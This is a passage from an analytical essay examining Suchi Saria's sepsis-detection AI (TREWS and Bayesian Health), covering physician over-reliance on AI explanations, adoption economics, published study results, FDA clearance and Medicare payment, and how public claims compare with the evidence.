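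The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation was a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. A global explanation was a typical X-ray of the same disease from the AI's supposed training data, with a statement that the AI had found the two images similar.

| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
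| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians did clearly better with the local explanation than with the global one. When it was wrong, they did slightly better with the global one, but that difference could easily be chance, and the researchers warn that they may have had too few such cases to detect a real one. Taken at face value, the figures imply that with advice that is right three-quarters of the time, as it was here, physicians would reach the correct diagnosis in about 75% of cases with local explanations and 70% with global ones. If all errors were equally serious, local explanations would remain better as long as the AI was right more than a quarter of the time.

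Physicians got only about one case in four right after wrong advice, whichever explanation they saw, which is more worrying than the gap between the two columns. The experiment can't show how many of those errors the advice caused, because physicians didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice and no group worked without AI. Some of the cases were hard anyway. Even with correct advice and a global explanation, fewer than half of the physicians identified a rib fracture.

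To study how the explanations worked, the researchers devised a measure that they call simple trust:

simple trust = percentage of agreement with the advice ÷ seconds spent on it

In the lecture, Saria gave the example of an X-ray that raises six possible findings, with the physician agreeing with the AI on two of them, or 33%. If the physician takes ten seconds, simple trust is 3.3% per second, and if they take twenty, it is half that. In the published version, the score is negative when the physician moves away from the advice, and more negative the faster they do so.

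Saria presented a high score as good when explanations help physicians reach the right answer sooner, but the formula doesn't measure whether the answer is right. A physician who sees at once that the AI has found a collapsed lung can get the same score as one who accepts a false diagnosis without looking properly. The researchers also describe simple trust as reliance without verification. Local explanations raised simple trust both when the advice was right and when it was wrong, so the feature that reduces under-reliance may also increase over-reliance. Part of the difference may be because a box on the image takes less time to read than a second X-ray.

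Physicians' accuracy differed between the two explanations, but their ratings of the AI's usefulness did not clearly differ, so a hospital that asks its staff which design they prefer could miss the difference in accuracy. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, told RSNA, the radiology society that publishes the journal, that relying too much on the computer is a problem because AI is not always right. In the NSF lecture, Saria was asked which harm from medical AI worried her most, and she called over-reliance on wrong advice the most likely one. Some TREWS users had the same worry. One told Henry and colleagues that many people would let a tool tell them what to do and stop assessing patients themselves.

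Saria suggested that showing the AI's confidence might tell physicians when to be careful. The experiment varied the stated confidence between 65 and 94%. When the advice was right, local explanations helped non-radiologists only at high confidence and radiologists only at low confidence. But the researchers had picked the percentages at random, so higher confidence did not mean the advice was more likely to be right. Saria's suggestion depends on confidence being informative, which this experiment could not test.

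Better explanations alone won't solve the problem. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), another experiment, found that a correct explanation could mislead users into accepting an AI's wrong answer. For example, a box may mark a real shadow on the lung while the diagnosis beside it is wrong. A physician who checks the box and finds the shadow may then accept the diagnosis too.

### Records and money

Even an alert that clinicians trust has to be connected to the hospital's computers, and someone has to pay for it. Saria ended her 2016 TEDxBoston talk with three requests. She asked talented engineers to choose health care over Wall Street. She asked policymakers to give medical-record companies reasons to open their systems, because she had spent more than a year working out how to connect TREWS to one. She also asked for a health system that rewards quality instead of volume. She said patients can rarely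 see how good a hospital's care is, though people can choose a restaurant by the quality of its food.

At TEDMED in 2020 Saria repeated the requests about records and money. By 2024 she was describing how her company had dealt with both problems for itself. She said on What's Your Problem that getting approval from the makers of electronic records took a couple of years. Borfitz reports that the software now works with all the major record systems.

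That solved the problem for Bayesian Health, but newcomers still need permission from health-record companies, and at least one of those companies, Epic, sells its own sepsis alert. When Goldstein suggested that such hurdles protected Bayesian Health from competitors, Saria agreed and said the company had invested in overcoming them. The closed records she complained about in 2016 had become, in part, a commercial advantage, and her company would have more rivals if policymakers granted her old request.

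Her argument about payment also changed. In 2016 she wanted to change how hospitals earn money, but in 2024 she accepted their narrow margins and looked for medical conditions in which better care also saves money. Her clearest example is bedsores, because patients who develop a serious one stay much longer. Nurses normally check every patient for risk twice a day. Saria told Borfitz that her software picks out the one patient in eight who is truly at risk, which could leave nurses with a tenth of the work. According to the company's own financial models, a group of four or five hospitals could gain at least $50 million from its software.

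This is a practical answer to thin margins, but it steers development towards conditions that are expensive for hospitals. Software would be harder to sell for a disease whose costs fall mainly on patients after they go home, even if earlier detection saved as many lives. The new Medicare payment for Bayesian Health's sepsis software helps with the cost, but it is based on use rather than results, so it still falls short of the payment for quality that she asked for in 2016.

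### Notes, billing and a third kind of treatment

In her August 2026 interview with NEJM AI, Saria complained that health AI increasingly prepares doctors for visits, transcribes conversations and supports billing, while comparatively few tools directly help doctors care for patients. Her own account of adoption explains much of this imbalance.

An AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the notes, immediately saves the doctor work. The doctor can spot most mistakes because the conversation has just happened. Paul Larson, who led a trial of one at Brown University Health, told Medicine@Brown that his notes used to take up to 90 minutes at the end of the day and now take five or six. A sepsis alert adds a task and may well be false. If it works, the patient doesn't get worse, which is hard for a busy doctor to notice. Scribes also suit the way hospitals earn money. Larson's team wanted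 to reduce burnout, but he said that some health systems justify the cost because doctors can see more patients. Saria criticised this kind of payment for volume in 2016.

Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026) gives a kinder view of the same tools. The physician Robert Wachter says scribes are not revolutionising medicine but do solve a real problem for doctors and patients, and he sees them as a sign that health care has learned not to go too far too fast. Saria had made a similar point in 2025, when she told Borfitz that transcription had removed some of the "fear factor" around AI. Scribes may therefore be making clinicians more willing to accept tools like hers, although a doctor who is happy to let software write up a visit may still resent it questioning a diagnosis.

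Saria proposes treating rigorous clinical software as a third kind of treatment, alongside drugs and devices. She had already used the comparison with drugs to argue for proper testing, and it also supports her case for insurance payment. Insurers already have ways of paying for drugs, and software that met the same standard of evidence could be paid for in the same way, instead of competing with AI scribes for a hospital's computing budget.

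But a drug acts on the body whether or not the doctor understands its chemistry, while an alert does nothing until a clinician responds, and the response depends on the people around it. At the hospital in the interview study, Saria's team tried TREWS in the emergency department for about four months before extending it to the wards. The team went to staff meetings, answered questions and adjusted the software after complaints. A hospital that bought the same software without that work might get a different result.

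## Do the published results support what she says in public?

Most of Saria's figures come from published studies, but in talks and interviews she often doesn't say what was counted or which patients a figure describes. Her most important result, a fall of nearly 20% in deaths, is a real difference between two groups of patients in a large study, but the study could not show that her software caused it.

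### The 2015 study

Saria told her TEDxBoston audience that TREWS could identify patients more than 24 hours before septic shock, and that it did 60% better than existing methods. The research behind this appeared in Science Translational Medicine in 2015. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review of applications in hospital infection control, describes the method. The researchers used past patients' records to fit a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how the risk of an event changes with a patient's measurements. They used the model to select the most informative measurements, including heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count, and combined them into a score called TREWScore. They then compared the scores with the patients' outcomes and with two existing tools.

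One of those tools was a routine screening protocol for septic shock. The other, MEWS, is a general severity score for surgical patients that hospitals also use to screen for sepsis, so beating it is a modest achievement. The 24 hours of warning are also easy to misread, because they are counted back from shock, the last stage of sepsis. A doctor may already have diagnosed sepsis and started antibiotics by the time the warning comes.

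A Dutch team later tried to use the score elsewhere. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) report difficulties with the kind of patients, the available measurements and the definition of the outcome. This would probably not surprise Saria, who said in the NSF lecture only that the 2015 work "showed promise" and that making it usable took another ten years.

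### What the 2022 figures count

The stronger evidence comes from two papers in Nature Medicine in July 2022, one by Roy Adams and colleagues on patients' outcomes and one by Katharine Henry and colleagues on how clinicians responded. Both cover two years of live use of TREWS at five academic and community hospitals affiliated with Johns Hopkins. Bayesian Health reported 764,707 encounters in its press release, 17,538 of them with sepsis. Saria has called this nearly three-quarters of a million patients, but one patient can have several encounters. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how AI is helping doctors identify and treat sepsis hours earlier* (2022) gives the number of patients as more than half a million.

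Her adoption figure is the easiest to misunderstand. On What's Your Problem she spoke of "ninety percent physician adoption", which sounds as if nine in ten physicians used the system, but the study's 89% is the share of alerts that clinicians evaluated. Henry and colleagues report that TREWS issued 31,591 alerts and that clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Out of every 100 alerts, clinicians therefore confirmed sepsis in about 34, evaluated about 55 without confirming it, and left 11 unevaluated. The adoption rate includes alerts that clinicians dismissed, however quickly they did so.

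Saria compares the 89% with a typical rate of about 10% for other alerts. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives a wider range for other systems, from 6 to 45%. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. Her 10% is therefore near the bottom of the range. Acknowledging an alert may also mean only clicking on it, while the TREWS figure covers alerts that a clinician evaluated. Even so, 89% is about twice the highest of the other rates and is good evidence that clinicians did not simply ignore TREWS.

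The claim of detection "5.7 hours earlier" applies to patients with sepsis who later died in hospital, and it dates from when the software was running in the background. Saria gave this qualification in the NSF lecture, but her company's press release left it out. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022) likewise ties its "nearly six hours" to the most severe cases. An early warning could matter most for these patients, but a hospital shouldn't expect the same lead for everyone. It also shouldn't expect to treat patients 5.7 hours sooner, since promptly confirmed alerts in the live study were associated with treatment nearly two hours sooner.

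"10x" has meant different things at different times. In the lecture, it meant performance ten times higher than that of other tools and current care. In the press release, Bayesian Health's collaborator Neri Cohen said the company's accuracy was ten times higher than its competitors'. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports a tenfold cut in false alerts, citing the company. Only the last is plausible as a general statement, because if one tool finds a third of all cases, another can find at most three times as many.

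TREWS could cut false alerts tenfold compared with a very inaccurate system, but the claim does not hold for every competitor. If one TREWS alert in three is correct, there are two false alerts for every true one. The other system would have to produce 20 false alerts for every true one, which means being correct less than 5% of the time. Some older systems may well be that inaccurate, because they go off when a patient shows two of four common warning signs, and Saria told Scientific American that many patients do so during a normal stay.

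### Did TREWS save lives?

Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged, comparing those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, gives the adjusted results. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% lower in relative terms (9.4 to 27.0%). These figures imply a death rate of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it, or one fewer death for every 30 patients.

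TREWS was running for both groups, so the study compares a fast response to its alerts with a slow one or none. Saria's listeners want to know how much installing TREWS reduced deaths, and that figure could differ a good deal from 18.7%, because some of the doctors who confirmed an alert promptly would have noticed the sepsis anyway.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. Freethink gives the example of an overstretched ward. With too few nurses, alerts wait longer and patients get worse care of every kind, so more of them die whether or not there is an alert. A doctor can easily confirm an alert for a patient with a clear infection and falling blood pressure, but may be unsure for hours about a patient with several illnesses, who may also be more likely to die. But if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, the prompt group will contain more people who were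 going to die, and the study will understate the benefit.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. Adams, who specialises in separating cause from association, told Freethink that a broad team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. But researchers can adjust only for what was recorded, and hospital records contain many blood pressure readings but much less about, for example, how busy the nurse was. Saria's counterfactual models have the same limit.

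The earlier treatment makes a benefit plausible, but as evidence it has the same weakness, because a doctor who quickly confirms sepsis has usually decided to treat it.

Saria's wording varies. On What's Your Problem she said, accurately, that outcomes were better in patients whose clinicians acted on the alert. In the NSF lecture she spoke of "the real impact on human life", with nearly 20% reductions in mortality. The World Economic Forum article quotes her as saying the approach "will save thousands of sepsis patients annually". Her company's press release used the careful word "associate" in its headline to link the results to lives saved with the software, but then quoted Cohen on what it meant "to reduce mortality by nearly 20%".

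Journalists often dropped the caution. Scientific American's headline states that the algorithm cut deaths, although the article later says the results "suggest" this. New India Abroad's *Here is how Suchi Saria's live-saving sepsis detecting platform works* reports that TREWS is already reducing sepsis mortality by 18%. Even the October 2026 commentary, written for readers who care about evidence, says that a trial "showed reduced sepsis mortality". Freethink was the exception, stating plainly that the study had found an association.

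### Cheap studies and expensive trials

Saria has defended studies like this one. In the NSF lecture she described large randomised trials as "ridiculously expensive" and a major obstacle to bringing new ideas into medicine. With electronic records, researchers can instead put software into ordinary care, track what happens next, and make use of differences in how clinicians practise. She argued that such studies can be much more efficient and still give high-quality evidence, under conditions closer to those in which hospitals will use the tool.

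She is right about the second part. A trial in one well-staffed unit with enthusiastic doctors might be of little use to a rural hospital, whereas the TREWS studies included community hospitals and thousands of clinicians on ordinary shifts. But the variation she wants to use is a problem, because whether a doctor answers an alert depends a lot on the patient and on what kind of day the doctor is having. If one ward got the software in March and another in June because the installers were busy, comparing the wards would come close to a fair test, since the delay would have nothing to do with the patients.

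Her argument also fits poorly with her comparison of algorithms to prescription drugs, since regulators normally expect randomised trials before approving a new drug. If software is to have the status of a medicine and be covered by insurance like one, people will ask for the same kind of proof.

The choice is less stark than she makes it, because researchers can randomise within normal care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, includes a trial from Thailand in which groups of patients at a single centre got either a machine-learning alert or conventional care. In the alert group, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the conventional-care group. Saria's team already introduced TREWS in stages in at least one hospital. If the team had randomised the order across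 enough wards and hospitals, it would have had much better evidence without needing a separate trial organisation.

### Tests by outsiders

The only randomised trial among the 11 studies in the 2025 review was the Thai one, which tested a different tool. Only three of the 11, including the TREWS study, measured results in real care. There still appears to be no randomised trial of TREWS, and no study by researchers without ties to its developers that measures its effect on deaths.

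The history of Epic's model shows why independent testing matters. In 2021, outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations. The model found 33% of sepsis cases with a specificity of 83%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. According to the October 2026 commentary, its reported success rate of 87% fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had largely learned to detect the doctors' suspicion. Saria's group has written about this problem, but that does not replace an independent check.

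Outside clinicians welcomed the 2022 results. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chaired the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that such software might become as vital to sepsis care as the electrocardiogram is to heart attack care. She liked that TREWS gave its reasons and did not block the doctor's screen. Mark Sendak of Duke University, who has a competing interest because he works on a similar tool called Sepsis Watch, praised the team for publishing a real-world evaluation but wanted standardised trials with partners who have no stake in the result. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) quotes the Harvard researchers Bates and Syrowatka on the need to test in diverse health systems. All five hospitals in the TREWS studies belonged to the university that licensed the technology to Bayesian Health.

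Results from a rival tool give some indirect support. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reports that COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, was associated with a fall in mortality of 1.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms, at two emergency departments. The relative figure is close to Saria's. But the researchers compared periods before and after they introduced the tool, so other improvements in care could have contributed. Although both studies have imperfect designs, their similar results make it more likely that sepsis alerts help. The size of the effect remains uncertain.

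There is little evidence from newer customers. epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026), a summary for clinicians, mentions lower mortality and shorter stays in real-world deployments. Hospitals that adopted the software later, such as Cleveland Clinic, do not appear to have published a study comparable to the one from Johns Hopkins.

### FDA clearance

The FDA's clearance letter and summary (2026) describe the most detailed public test of the company's current product. The agency cleared the "Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device" on 30 April 2026 through the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company tested it on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer first screened out patients with no sign of infection and organ dysfunction. Physicians then reviewed the rest, without knowing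 the computer's conclusions, and decided who had sepsis and when it began.

The device flagged 185 of the 233 encounters with sepsis, a sensitivity of 79.4%. The company wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 80%, but the device missed that target, with an interval of 74.2% to 84.6%. Its specificity of 89.5% met the corresponding target. The FDA still cleared the device based on its overall performance, including how often individual flags were right.

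Only 221 of 1,895 flags, or 11.7%, came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. A nurse would see more than seven wrong flags for every right one. But the same patient can be flagged several times, and about 19% of flagged encounters were flagged correctly.

| | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts counted as right | What made an alert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS at five hospitals | 82% | about 34% | A clinician confirmed sepsis |
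| Epic's model in the 2021 test | 33% | 12% | The patient had sepsis, by the researchers' definition |
| Bayesian Health's device in the FDA summary | 79% | 12% of flags, about 19% of flagged encounters | The flag came within 24 hours of onset, as reviewers judged it |

The last two rows look more alike than they are. About 3% of encounters in the FDA study involved sepsis, while Epic's figures imply a share of almost 7%, and a larger share of alerts is false when a condition is rarer. At 3%, about 6% of the Epic model's alerts would have been correct. Counted by encounter, the share for Bayesian Health's device was about three times as high, and the device also found far more of the cases. This is a substantial improvement, but far less than tenfold.

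Given Epic's history, the timing of the flags also matters. The FDA study counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset, so some correct flags may have come after doctors had recognized the sepsis. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports the company's statement that its platform is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis "before clinical suspicion". The FDA cleared the device for use whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, which is a weaker claim. The FDA's summary doesn't give how often the flag came before doctors suspected sepsis.

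Bayesian Health's use of the 510(k) route shows that another sepsis tool was already on the market. That tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis, also uses machine learning, but it gives a single prediction, and only after a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. The Bayesian Health device uses 115 kinds of data, compared with ImmunoScore's 22, and updates its assessment throughout the hospital stay. These differences fit the company's May 2026 claim that its device is the first "continuous" AI sepsis monitor to get 510(k) clearance. The CIDRAP headline is less precise, since ImmunoScore also warns of sepsis that has yet to develop.

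MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that Saria sees the clearance as validation of her company's broader vision. The clearance does support one of her long-standing demands, because the company had to submit a plan for monitoring the device after release and investigating any drop in performance. But it is not evidence that the device reduces deaths, which the study did not measure. In the NSF lecture Saria pointed to 500 or more FDA-authorised AI devices as a sign that research was reaching patients, but her own device shows that authorisation can rest on accuracy alone.

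### The Medicare payment

The Medicare add-on payment that Bayesian Health announced in September 2026 has separate requirements. A technology must normally be new, cost more than the standard payment covers, and substantially improve care compared with existing options. Bayesian Health's device has the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which speeds up the review of promising products for serious conditions, and devices with that designation have been able to qualify without proving the last point. If the company used this route, the payment means that Medicare accepted its case on cost, not that Medicare found the software saves lives. The payment also lasts only a few years, after which hospitals will have to find the money elsewhere.

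### Her forecasts

At TEDxBoston in 2016, Saria expected wider use within a year. She was roughly right about the first step, since by late 2017 TREWS was running in the emergency department of the community hospital in the interview study. Use beyond Johns Hopkins took much longer. Diagnostics World News (2025) reported that the company had partnered with "numerous other health systems" but had not yet named them publicly.

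Her other forecast was much bolder. In February 2024 Goldstein asked her on What's Your Problem where things would be in five years if all went well, and she hoped for 60, 70 or 80% of the US market. The country has about 6,000 hospitals, so by a simple count even 60% would mean about 3,600 of them by early 2029. More than half of that time has passed, and the company still refers in its publicity to multiple health systems. She did name FDA approval as the next step, and it came about two years later. She also said that most hospitals wait for a few to lead, so growth could speed up now that the software has clearance and a Medicare payment, though it would have to speed up enormously to reach 60% in time.
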